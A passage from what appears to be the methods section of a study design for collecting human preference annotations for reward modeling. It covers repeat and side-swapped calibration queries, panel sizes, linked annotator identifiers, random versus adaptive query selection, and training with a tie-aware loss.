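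Each annotator answers five calibration queries a second time unchanged and another five with the sides swapped. Across 100 people, this gives the interval of ±3.5 points calculated above. Ten repeats per person are too few to justify excluding anyone for inconsistency. The one-week gap before the repeats makes the first answers harder to remember than the three-day gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

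For every new query, the software randomises which option appears on each side and records the placement, so 10,000 answers are enough to measure a shared preference for one side to within about one percentage point. Repeating a query with the sides swapped also identifies people who always click on the left, who would look consistent on an exact repeat.

**Panel pairs.** Ten annotators per pair see all the options, and ten must choose A or B. According to the soft-label study, ten answers with all the options available are roughly enough to estimate answer shares. *PainterBench* (2026) calculates that a reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, where ρ is the reliability of one rating, so ten are enough if ρ is at least 0.23. The forced choices show what people do without a tie button. If the pairs resemble the earlier 30/10/60 example, 250 answers in each format could probably distinguish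 fair guessing from Davidson's model, but could not reliably distinguish either from Rao-Kupper.

**Linked identifiers.** Every answer carries an anonymous annotator number, a time and its place in the session. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds that answers from the same people allow stronger tests of whether preferences are stable. Ignoring these links can make a sample look more informative than it is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for raters' behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

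**Choice of queries.** The first session uses randomly chosen pairs, because simulations by Keswani and colleagues show how early answers can misdirect an adaptive method. In the second session, an adaptive method could choose up to 25 of each person's 35 training pairs. The other ten are still chosen at random, so the developer can check whether the adaptive choices helped.

The developer then trains the model on every first-time answer with a tie-aware loss, estimating the tie threshold from the data, and tests it on the 525 pairs not used in training. If annotators contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, separate systems for different groups would have little consistent disagreement to learn from.
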